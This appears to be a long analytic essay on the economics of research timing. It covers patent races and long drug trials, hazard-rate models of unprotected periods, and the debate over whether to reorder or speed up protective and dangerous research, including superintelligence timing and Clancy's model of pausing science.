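Protective research is often slow, and patents are worth less to firms that take a long time to reach the market. Drug companies nearly always file before they test a drug on people, because a rival could get the patent first if they waited. Part of the patent's term therefore passes during the trials.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, work out how much this matters. Suppose a patent lasts 20 years, trials take *t* years, and competitors copy the drug as soon as the patent expires. If the firm is no more impatient than society, it has the drug to itself for this share of the drug's useful life:

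1 − *δ*^(20 − *t*).

Here *δ* is how much a year of the drug's use is worth compared with the year before, allowing for interest and the chance that something better replaces it. If *δ* is 0.95, an invented figure, the firm's share is about 58 percent when the trials last 3 years and about 10 percent when they last 18.

Those trial lengths are real. Two prostate cancer studies appeared in the same medical journal in 2011. One tested a treatment for advanced cancer, took 3 years and had a private sponsor. The other tested a treatment for early cancer and took 18 years, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for it. (American law extends some drug patents to make up for lost time, which softens the effect.)

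The same pattern appears in cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Budish and colleagues count more than 17,000 trials for patients whose cancer had come back, and fewer than 500 to prevent cancer. This gap doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because prevention may be scientifically harder or patients may want it less. Society also prefers quick results, so even a planner would favour short trials to some extent.

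Leukaemias and lymphomas allow a better test. *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (American Economic Association, 2015) explains that regulators generally let firms use blood cell counts instead of survival data as evidence that a drug for these cancers works. Trials for the less deadly kinds therefore need not take longer than trials for the deadlier ones. If firms neglect early cancers because the science is hard, they should neglect the milder blood cancers too, but they don't. Budish and colleagues also find that long trials deter private funders more than public ones. American regulators had approved six drugs for preventing cancer, all on the basis of either publicly funded trials or a substitute for survival data.

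Budish, Roin and Williams estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life, worth some $89 billion, because of the delay built into long trials. They can't say how much of this loss is due to patents and how much to corporate impatience. The study is evidence that protections requiring long trials arrive late. It doesn't show whether dangerous technologies arrive early, because drugs for late-stage cancer aren't dangerous in the sense that matters here. But late protection and early danger would each lengthen the time people go unprotected. A universal vaccine would probably need such long trials, because its makers would have to show that it works against many strains and keeps working for years.

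### Races in the patent records

Economists had little evidence on patent races until recently, because they could see the winner's patent but had no good way of finding the loser. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found losers by using software to search more than four million letters from American patent examiners for a particular type of rejection. The patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months. If a second firm files for the same invention in that time, the examiner later rejects the overlapping claims and cites the earlier application.

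They found that 10 to 11 percent of patents were in races. The share was about 16 percent in computing, 13 percent in communications and only 5 percent in biotechnology. These figures exclude races in which one firm gave up before filing. Thompson suggests in *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (IPWatchdog, 2020) that biotechnology firms may avoid races by buying their rivals or leaving a field, since nobody wants to pay for medical trials and end up without a patent. So for the virologist with a method for making a virus more contagious, scientific credit may be a stronger reason to hurry than patents.

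Losing a patent race is also less damaging than most theories assume. About a third of losers abandoned their applications, compared with about 12 percent of winners. The rest still got patents, though narrower ones. Hill and Stein similarly found that scooped biologists lost some of the credit but kept much of it.

To measure what winning does, Thompson and Kuhn compared rivals who had filed within six months of each other, when the order was probably close to chance. The winners did 14 percent more follow-up research than the losers, and it stayed closer to the patented invention. The losers tended to look for a way around the patent. So whichever invention comes first pulls some later research towards it, which matters if the invention is dangerous, but 14 percent is a modest pull. (Thompson and Kuhn call it a lower bound, because they know little about the losers who gave up.)

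They found no effect on a firm's total research spending or its profits, perhaps because large firms win and lose many races at once. Hong (2024) argues in *Beyond the finish line* that leading technology firms innovate more after a loss than after a win, because their managers worry about how a loss looks. Both could be right, since a firm that loses one race may drop that project and work harder on others.

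### When buyers pay for safety

Inventors rarely keep all the value of what they invent. Budish and colleagues cite estimates that drug companies generally keep between 2 and 20 percent. This reduces the amount of research, but it need not change the order in which firms pursue inventions. If every inventor kept a tenth of the value, firms would rank inventions much as a planner would, apart from the effects of racing. The order changes when some inventors can keep a larger share than others, and inventors of protective technologies often keep very little.

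One reason is that much protection is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay. Budish and colleagues give the example of a trial of whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No company would fund it, because anybody could use the answer for free. A vaccine is easier to sell, but it also makes people who never bought it less likely to meet an infected person, and the maker can't charge them for that protection. In the two-researcher example, the protective problem may look like the lesser one only because most of the people it protects don't pay.

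The other reason is that dangerous products often harm people who neither buy nor sell them. A power company that fits carbon capture pays the whole cost and gets a tiny share of the benefit, so it won't pay much for a better design unless it is forced to. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argues in *Distorted Innovation* that differences between technologies in outside harm and profit margins can systematically steer innovation in the wrong direction.

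Markets reward safety when buyers bear the danger themselves and can see it. The first jet airliner in passenger service was the British de Havilland Comet, which began flying passengers in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, and investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin. A redesigned Comet returned to service in 1958, in the same month that Boeing's 707 entered service. Although de Havilland had reached the market first, airlines bought far more 707s. Safety was not the only reason, since the 707 was also larger and faster. But airlines had a strong reason to consider safety, because an airline that buys an unsafe aeroplane can lose both the aeroplane and its customers.

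These conditions also change the outcome of the two-researcher example. Suppose whoever buys the better solution bears the cost of 4, and buyers know this. They would pay nothing for the better solution if it came before the protective one. Both competitors would then start on the protective problem, though they would only narrowly prefer it.

The market only partly succeeded even with the Comet. Buyers learned of the danger from fatal crashes, and it took a government inquiry to find the cause. The market could correct itself only because each accident did limited damage and everyone could see which aeroplane had failed. Some cases fall between the Comet and the power station. A bank, for example, has good reason to buy encryption that can withstand a quantum computer, because thieves could otherwise steal its own money, but it has less reason to protect old records whose exposure would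 hurt only its former customers.

The method for making a virus more contagious is nearly the opposite of the Comet. Most of its victims would never have dealt with the laboratory or firm that developed it, and they might never learn where the virus came from.

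## How much danger a change of order removes

Credit and profit can both bring a dangerous discovery into the world before anyone has a defence against it. If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year and the unprotected period lasts *g* years, the chance of a catastrophe during it is

1 − exp(−*hg*).

This is the continuous form of 1 − (1 − *h*)^*g*, and the two are nearly identical when *h* is small.

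In an invented example, a dangerous discovery arrives in year 10, protection against it arrives in year 15, and the hazard rate for catastrophe in between is 2 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe is then 9.5 percent. If protection arrived three years sooner, the chance would be 3.9 percent, and if it arrived before year 10, the chance would be zero. Delaying the dangerous discovery by three years has the same effect as advancing protection by three, because either change leaves two unprotected years.

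Bostrom similarly writes of vulnerabilities "opening and closing". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that this fits badly with his comparison of inventions to balls drawn from an urn. If each ball's colour did not depend on the balls already drawn, no invention could make a later one safer. The order of discoveries matters only because the danger of each one depends on what people have discovered before it.

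### Rivals, rising hazards and uncertain dates

A scientist who holds back a discovery for three years may delay it by less than that. If a rival would publish six months after she could have, the unprotected period shrinks only from five years to four and a half, and the risk falls only from 9.5 to 8.6 percent. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the good point that scientists often call blocking research futile because somebody else will do it anyway, but almost never raise this objection when offered more money. If other people would do the work anyway, extra funding for protective research also achieves less than it seems to.

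Advancing protection and delaying the dangerous discovery by the same amount of time reduce risk equally only if the hazard rate is constant. Suppose the rate rises by half a percentage point a year as equipment gets cheaper, from 1 percent in the first unprotected year to 3 percent in the fifth. The total risk over the five years is 9.6 percent, the same as at a constant 2 percent a year. Advancing protection by three years cuts the total to 2.5 percent because it removes the last three years, when the risk is highest. Delaying the dangerous discovery by three years cuts it only to 5.4 percent because it removes the first three years, when the risk is lowest.

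Nobody knows the dates in advance, either. Suppose protection is equally likely to arrive in year 8 or year 22, still an average of year 15. The average risk is then 10.7 percent, and advancing protection by three years lowers it to 8.2 percent. This is less than half the gain with certain dates, because half the time protection would have come first anyway. GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015) gives a similar example, in which advanced AI would arrive in 2050 and a dangerous form of manufacturing in 2060. Speeding up the AI would not reduce that danger, even if the AI offered complete protection against it, because the AI would already arrive first.

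One way to deal with uncertain dates is to make the pace of the dangerous work depend on the progress of the protective work, as MichaelA suggests. In the same example, delaying the dangerous discovery by three years in every case leaves an average risk of 8.2 percent. Delaying it by six years only when the protective work is late leaves an average risk of 5.7 percent, and the average delay is still three years. Somebody would have to notice in time that the protective work was late, and have the power to slow the dangerous work.

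### Weak protection and step risk

Most protection is partial. Bostrom's examples include background checks on staff at some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everybody buy a machine that makes it. The remaining hazard lasts as long as people can use the dangerous discovery. The table shows the chance of catastrophe over the 50 years after a dangerous discovery with a hazard rate of 2 percent a year.

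| How much of the hazard protection removes | Five years late | Two years late | In place first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 24.4% | 20.7% | 18.1% |
| 90 percent | 17.3% | 12.7% | 9.5% |
| All of it | 9.5% | 3.9% | 0% |

Over 50 years, protection that removes 90 percent of the hazard but arrives five years after the dangerous research prevents slightly more harm than protection that removes 80 percent and arrives before it. A funder who considers only order could therefore rush out a weak defence when a stronger one would have taken only a little longer.

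A shorter unprotected period also does not reduce step risk. If the first experiment carries a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic accident, the total risk in the original example rises from 9.5 to 14.0 percent. Advancing protection by three years reduces the total to 8.7 percent, but protection that arrives the day after the experiment still leaves a 5 percent risk. A universal vaccine could reduce that 5 percent only if people had already received it when the virus escaped.

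### Protection that depends on the danger

Sometimes researchers can't develop protection until the dangerous discovery has been made, as with a vaccine tailored to an engineered strain. If they then need four years, the risk during that unprotected period is 7.7 percent, whether the discovery comes in year 10 or year 40. Delaying the discovery postpones this risk without reducing it. Having factories and trial sites ready might shorten the unprotected period, and cutting it to one year would reduce the risk to 2.0 percent.

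Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that protection against dangerous AI is partly of this kind. Until the system exists, safety researchers have to study its weaker predecessors and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their work. He therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

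The plan only works if someone can have a dangerous thing without yet being exposed to it. A company might manage that with an AI system if it can contain the system and its rivals also hold back, but a virologist who has already published a method can't. Bostrom also expects that systems close to the final one may make the world more dangerous during the pause, for instance by helping people make biological weapons or by raising the stakes enough to start a war. The rates of progress in his model are assumptions, since nobody has yet had such a system to study.

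Protection may also depend on the danger for political reasons. Bostrom's 2014 book describes an argument that he finds in the writings of Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. The argument is that people will prepare seriously for a dangerous technology only once a large effort to build it is under way, because they won't take it seriously before then. An effort that starts early will take longer to succeed, because it has less existing technology to build on, so people will have longer to prepare. On this argument, the effort should therefore start at once.

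This argument uses the need for caution as a reason to hurry, and Bostrom doesn't endorse it. It works only if the early start lengthens the period of preparation by more than it shortens the wait for the technology as a whole, and people use that period to prepare. It also requires treating the public as too foolish to respond to an honest warning. Bostrom worries that if everyone argued this way, nobody could trust what anyone else said.

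### Which danger to face first

Some dangerous technologies would also protect people from other dangers, so delaying them would leave people exposed to those dangers for longer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology because a superintelligence that went well could prevent people from using nanotechnology in war or terrorism, while nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer.

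Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10 percent risk. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes the risk from nanotechnology, so the total risk is 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. Superintelligence should come first even if it is by far the more dangerous. If its risk were 60 percent, the total would be 60 percent with superintelligence first and 64 percent with nanotechnology first.

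In 2014 Bostrom called this a preferred order of arrival and extended it to other dangerous technologies, including synthetic biology and climate engineering. He also saw the argument's main weakness, that it assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. In the example, if the extra time reduced the risk from superintelligence from 20 percent to less than about 11 percent, it would be safer to let nanotechnology come first. Bostrom gave strong reasons to expect the risk to fall somewhat over several decades, chiefly that researchers would have longer to work out how to control a superintelligence. He also thought that a ten-year delay would add little danger, because a world limited to the technology of 2014 would be very unlikely to destroy itself within a decade. In 2003 he had wanted superintelligence "as soon as possible", though with great care.

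Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) works out how long to wait. Let *b* be the hazard rate from everything else, and let *p*(*T*) be the chance that a superintelligence launched in year *T* turns out to be safe and ends the other dangers. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

exp(−*bT*) × *p*(*T*).

This keeps rising as long as *p* grows each year by a percentage greater than *b*. If the risk of the launch falls by a tenth each year and *b* is 0.1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent. The same reasoning applies to a climate engineering project that would end one danger but could cause a disaster of its own.

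A government that cared mainly about its own survival would set *b* higher, since it could fall in a war that humanity survived. With *b* at 1 percent a year, it would launch as soon as the risk fell to about 9 percent. Binder therefore warns that publishing a safety technique may increase the danger, by making a launch safe enough for a selfish government but not for humanity. This could happen, but only if the government would otherwise have held off, or if someone more careful would have launched first. If it was going to launch at 9 percent anyway, a technique that lets it launch sooner at 8 percent does no harm.

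Attempts to estimate the trade-off realistically disagree even about whether hurrying AI raises or lowers the total risk. GiveWell used a survey from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, with 5 percentage points of that from AI. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over the years from 2015 and safe AI would end those other risks, each year sooner that AI arrives removes 0.16 points. If twenty more years of research would halve the risk from AI, each year sooner also adds 0.125 points, so hurrying is very slightly safer.

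In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this chance by one percentage point. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so they give almost no reason to hurry to build it. GiveWell's figure for all other dangers is about a sixth of the reduction McAleese expects from a year of safety research.

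The disagreement is about how much a year of safety research achieves, which neither source has measured. GiveWell had little confidence in the survey, and McAleese calls his own estimates very uncertain. But the case for hurrying looks more sensitive to its assumptions. Its margin is only about 0.04 points a year, and that margin disappears if the risk from AI is much above 5 percent. Brian Tomasik commented on GiveWell's post that he thought AI was nearly ten times as dangerous as everything else combined. At that ratio, hurrying by a year would be a mistake if it raised the risk from AI by even an eighth of a percent of its previous level.

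The other dangers might be larger than Bostrom assumes. *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on his book, reports an argument for this from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation around any of them, so at least one step on the way to a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something usually stops civilisations like ours. It probably isn't runaway AI, because such an AI would itself spread through space and we would see it. So the danger probably comes before superintelligence, which is a reason to want superintelligence sooner. But the hard step could just as well be the origin of life, which is behind us. A commenter on the notes adds that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising the universe.

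These estimates also leave out the harm from waiting, during which about 170,000 people die every day. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, which leaves out the future generations who would lose the most from extinction. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would give them about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then lengthen their lives on average as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent. That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

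### Technology couplings

Speeding up a protective technology can also bring forward a dangerous one. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where work on one technology reliably leads to another, because the second is a necessary step towards the first or an obvious next step after it.

His main example is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Suppose this is the safest route to machine intelligence, AI designed from first principles is the next safest, and neuromorphic AI is the most dangerous. Neuromorphic AI imitates parts of the brain without copying any particular person's brain. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* compares this to copying a classmate's exam answers, since the programmers need not understand why their system works. Funding brain emulation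 could lead to neuromorphic AI, because researchers might learn enough to build it long before they could copy a whole brain. A funder who backed AI designed from first principles instead might at least get the second-safest outcome.

It is debatable how much research on brain emulation would also advance AI. Bostrom thinks that emulation may need no major new theory, only better scanning and good models of small parts of the brain. But AI researchers have often borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour, as they did for artificial neural networks and for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. Even a successful emulation would not end the danger, because somebody would probably build a more powerful AI afterwards, and humanity would have to survive that too.

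In the original example, a programme that advances protection by three years helps only if it advances the dangerous discovery by less than three years. If it advances the dangerous discovery by one year, the unprotected period is three years and the risk is 5.8 percent. If it advances the discovery by four years, the period is six years and the risk is 11.3 percent, which is worse than doing nothing. A vaccine programme could have this problem if its researchers had to learn how to make viruses more contagious to test their vaccines.

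### When order matters

Order matters most when the hazard rate is substantial, the unprotected period would otherwise be long, and researchers can develop strong protection without first making the dangerous discovery. A universal vaccine would meet the last condition if it is feasible at all.

If the hazard rate is extremely high, the order of discoveries matters a great deal, but a small improvement in timing removes almost none of the danger. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. If the use of such weapons would devastate civilisation after six months on average, the chance of disaster is over 99.9 percent in five unprotected years and still 98 percent in two. Protection would have to arrive before the weapons or within weeks of them.

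Order matters little when the hazard rate is very low or when most of the danger lies in a step that protection can't make safer. If the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, having protection arrive two years late instead of five removes only 0.3 percentage points of risk. That reduction may still be worthwhile if the catastrophe is human extinction, but delaying a useful technology by three years could easily do more harm than it prevents.

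Changing the dates of discoveries doesn't change the risk if protection was going to come first anyway, or if it always takes the same time to develop once the danger exists. If protection is impossible, as Bostrom thinks may be true of nuclear weapons, there is no good order to aim for, and delay only adds some safe years. At a hazard of 2 percent a year, a dangerous discovery made in year 10 creates a 55 percent chance of catastrophe by year 50. Delaying the discovery by three years lowers that to 52 percent, and the hazard continues after year 50 in either case.

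## Whether speeding up all research would do as well

Rewards for being first speed up both protective and dangerous research, so they may do no harm and may even help. In the earlier example, a dangerous discovery arrives in year 10, protection arrives in year 15, and the hazard rate in between is 2 percent a year. If all research ran twice as fast, the dangerous discovery would arrive in year 5 and protection in year 7.5. The unprotected period would shrink from 5 years to 2.5, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 9.5 to 4.9 percent.

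Speeding up all research would have a large practical advantage over changing the order, because nobody would have to work out in advance which discovery was dangerous. The ordinary benefits of research would also come sooner. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, thinks that better medicine and greater prosperity for the billions of people now alive largely justify accelerating AI.

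Competition seems to speed up research, though it probably doesn't double the pace. In Hill and Stein's survey, the prospect of a rival cut the planned length of a project from 17 months to 11. If every project leading to either discovery were shortened in that proportion, the unprotected period would last about 3.2 years and the risk would be 6.3 percent.

But if competition brings both dates forward by the same three years, the unprotected period still lasts five years and the risk stays the same. Speed makes people safer in this example only if it shortens the time between the two discoveries.

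| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 15 | 9.5% |
| Both three years sooner | Year 7 | Year 12 | 9.5% |
| All research twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 4.9% |
| Protection alone 2.5 years sooner | Year 10 | Year 12.5 | 4.9% |
| Protection alone 5 years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0% |

Doubling the speed of all research therefore reduces the risk by the same amount as making one protective discovery two and a half years earlier. If the dangerous discovery still comes first, some risk remains however fast research goes.

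### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the fullest case for speeding up all research. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A standstill is also dangerous if dangerous technologies already exist, whereas other economists had compared risky growth with a standstill they assumed was perfectly safe. If a civilisation stopped advancing and faced a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe each year, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand.

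The mathematics is in the December 2024 version. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start by supposing that the hazard rate, *δ*, depends only on the level of technology, *A*, and that technology passes through each level once. Total exposure is then

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*,

where *v*(*A*) is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level *A*. The chance that the catastrophe never happens is e^(−*X*). The integral adds up the hazard rate at each level times the time spent there, so moving through a level twice as fast halves what it contributes.

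If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly, *X* is infinite. A catastrophe is then certain eventually, and a temporary burst of speed can't make it more or less likely. If the hazard rate falls fast enough, *X* is finite and going faster reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Each year might be safer than a year is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe. *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, by Aschenbrenner, argues that stagnation is risky and that growth leads to safety.

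Making all research happen three years earlier does help in this model, because the world is already in some danger today. The example in the table has no hazard before the dangerous discovery. If the world also faces another hazard of 0.1 percent a year, which the same protection would end, moving both dates three years earlier cuts the total risk from 10.9 to 10.6 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner judge a policy by whether the catastrophe ever happens, however far off, which is a demanding standard that not everyone shares. They show that acceleration can bring catastrophe sooner if it is certain to happen eventually. They also accept, in their slides, that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Someone who cares mainly about the next fifty years could accept all of their mathematics and still want dangerous technologies to come slowly.

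### Growing rich enough to be careful

None of this is a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to fall because people buy more safety as they get richer. They call the resulting pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Other economists have described the same pattern for pollution.

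In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a society consumes a share *x* of what its technology would allow and gives up the rest for the sake of safety. The hazard rate is

*δ* = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*,

where *k* is a constant and *β* is greater than *α*, which is greater than zero. Better technology is therefore more dangerous if *x* stays the same, but a society that kept its consumption level and spent all its gains on safety could make the hazard rate fall. Poor societies consume everything, and the danger grows with their technology. In a rich society, a little more consumption adds hardly anything to people's lives, and they have more to lose by dying. They start to give up consumption, and the hazard rate comes down.

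The risk of catastrophe falls fast enough for long-term survival only if each doubling of consumption is worth less to people than the one before, as most estimates in macroeconomics suggest. If each doubling is worth as much as the last, catastrophe is still certain eventually.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration starts in 1949, with the hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year today and a peak around 2049. They chose the numbers to produce this peak, so it is not a forecast. In the illustration, the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. After the peak, the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent of its value each year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Most of the remaining danger therefore comes after the peak.

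They then suppose that all technology jumps ahead by ten years, which raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. That gain matters when the stake is human extinction, but it is small for a decade of progress in everything. Protection that removed the hazard for just the next ten years, and changed nothing else, would achieve the same gain.

The economist Charles Jones argued in *Life and Growth* (2016) that richer societies shift their research towards saving lives. In his model, inventors choose between ordinary and life-saving technologies, and as people grow richer they accept slower growth in return for a better chance of survival. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, summarises Jones's evidence that health has taken a rising share of research and development and a sharply rising share of total spending. Higher prices don't explain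 all of this, because people also seem to use many more health services than before. Clancy adds that the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen steeply since 1970.

This is good evidence that rich people buy more safety for themselves, but weaker evidence that they will buy protection against catastrophes, much of which is a public good. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly one dollar in every 725,000 that people consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and the many precautions people take against smaller disasters. They are probably right, but even a hundred times that figure would be small.

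According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model made consumption the source of existential risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. A society can't make an engineered virus less likely by buying fewer cars. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the later model avoids this criticism, and it does make the hazard rate rise with technology. But it still assumes that giving up consumption increases safety at a predictable rate.

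### When speed raises the risk

The result holds only if everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. In a counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with time *t* as 1/(1 + *t*)², regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + *t*), the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the safety factor doesn't shrink fast enough to offset the growth, and catastrophe is certain.

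Vaccines could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that the 15 years before protection arrives consist of 9 years of research and 6 years of trials, and that the trials can't be shortened because researchers have to wait to see who falls ill. If research doubles its pace, the dangerous discovery arrives in year 5 and protection in year 10.5. The risk rises from 9.5 to 10.4 percent. With these dates, doubling the pace of research increases the risk whenever more than 5 of protection's 15 years can't be shortened. A universal vaccine could easily need more than 5 such years, and so could any protection that depends on new laws or treaties.

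Credit and patents reward people for being first, but they don't speed up all research evenly, since they favour the problems that are most rewarding or quickest to solve. So even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that faster progress in everything would be safer, these rewards may not be safe.

Speeding up research also does less to reduce step risk. If the chance of disaster at each step is fixed, only stopping before the dangerous step would help. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the same reasoning to proposals for pacing AI, where a slowdown adds months of exposure to state risk and doesn't change step risk.

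Rushing may make the step itself more dangerous. In the earlier example with a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic accident in the first experiment, the total risk was 14.0 percent. Doubling the pace of all research lowers the total to 9.6 percent if the chance of an accident stays the same. If rushing doubles that chance to 10 percent, the total is 14.4 percent, slightly worse than at the original pace. If the chance of an accident rises in proportion to the pace, the safest pace is about 1.4 times the original.

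Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion in general terms in their latest version. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that faster growth increases this kind of risk if the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. There may then be a safest speed, and going faster than that does harm. The safest speed is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

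Precautions can offset some of this. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases guards against an accident at any laboratory in the area, so protecting against ten experiments at once costs no more than protecting against one. Protective equipment, however, has to be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that they model all safety work as if it were like wastewater monitoring, which makes speed look safer.

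Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume, in deriving their Kuznets curve, that a planner spends money on safety whenever the benefit is worth the cost. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024), who argue that governments fall far short of this. Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate that this spending is about 0.06 percent of world consumption over the decade.

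Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology down is safer only if policy failure is both severe and lasting. If Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right, the failure is already severe, but no one knows whether it will last.

### Speed and order together

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion is compatible with putting protective discoveries first. Their model treats technology as a single quantity that goes up, so it can't show which discoveries should come before others. They acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also warn that their results don't cover a change that brings dangerous technologies forward without changing when protective ones arrive.

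Aschenbrenner had separated the two kinds of research in an earlier paper, where inventors could work on either consumption or safety. There too, he found that faster growth could improve humanity's chances in the long run. But he concluded that it may be impossible to avoid an eventual catastrophe if larger economies are much more dangerous and research quickly gets harder.

Speed and order can be put in the same formula. If all research runs *s* times as fast and the unprotected period would otherwise last *g* years, the risk is

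1 − exp(−*hg*/*s*).

A better order reduces *g*, and a faster pace raises *s*. The better the order already is, the less risk a faster pace removes. Doubling the pace removes 4.6 percentage points of risk when *g* is five years, but only 1.9 when *g* is two years.

The two approaches do conflict when someone tries to improve the order of discoveries by slowing all research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour measures against risk only if they are well targeted and slow general progress only a little. Those conditions would allow a vaccine programme but rule out a halt to all biology.

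Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, a commentary on the 2024 version of their paper, goes further and ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, is more accurate. It accepts that standing still is dangerous but points out that people can still disagree about whether to accelerate, change the order of research or stop.

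### What a year of science is worth

Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the choice. He compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause somewhat reduces people's income and health later on, but it also delays by a year the point when small groups can engineer much deadlier viruses. He calls the period after that point the time of perils, and he excludes the dangers of AI itself from it.

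Clancy explains the method with a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. If the time of perils adds a chance *d* of dying each year, an extra year means an expected loss of 2*d* lifetimes, since the child's death would also prevent the grandchild's life. A year of science raises the grandchild's income by about 0.25 percent, which Clancy values at 0.125 percent of a lifetime's welfare. Longer life is worth another 0.261 percent. The pause and the year of science are equally good when 2*d* = 0.386 percent, so the break-even value of *d* is about 0.2 percent a year.

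His full model covers everyone alive now or later. It gives less weight to distant effects because it assumes about a 2 percent chance each year of a change so great that past trends stop being a guide. In his preferred version, the break-even figure is 0.12 percent, roughly the share of the world's people who died because of Covid-19 in 2021. The time of perils would have to kill about that share every year before a pause was worthwhile.

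To estimate the actual danger, Clancy drew on a forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks and revised their estimates. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts in the subjects debated. He used their answers to work out how much the annual risk of dying from an engineered virus would rise once the time of perils began, in about 2037 or 2038.

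| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Added risk of human extinction per year | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

Both figures for the risk of death are well below the break-even level, even though the experts' figure amounts to another Covid-19 every two and a half years. If extinction were impossible, faster science would clearly be worth it. Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

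Extinction changes the answer because it would also prevent all future lives. Under the experts' forecasts, faster science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth far more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Neither set of forecasts deserves much confidence, since only 14 of the experts worked on biosecurity and nobody has a record of predicting events like these. The forecasts also predate most of the recent progress in AI, which Clancy expected to make biological weapons easier to build.

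The same forecasts give some support to the idea that the danger will pass. The biosecurity experts put the annual chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of people at 0.18 percent before 2030, 0.35 percent from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05 percent after that. Clancy treats this as weak evidence, but if the forecasts are right, faster science might get the world through the most dangerous period sooner.

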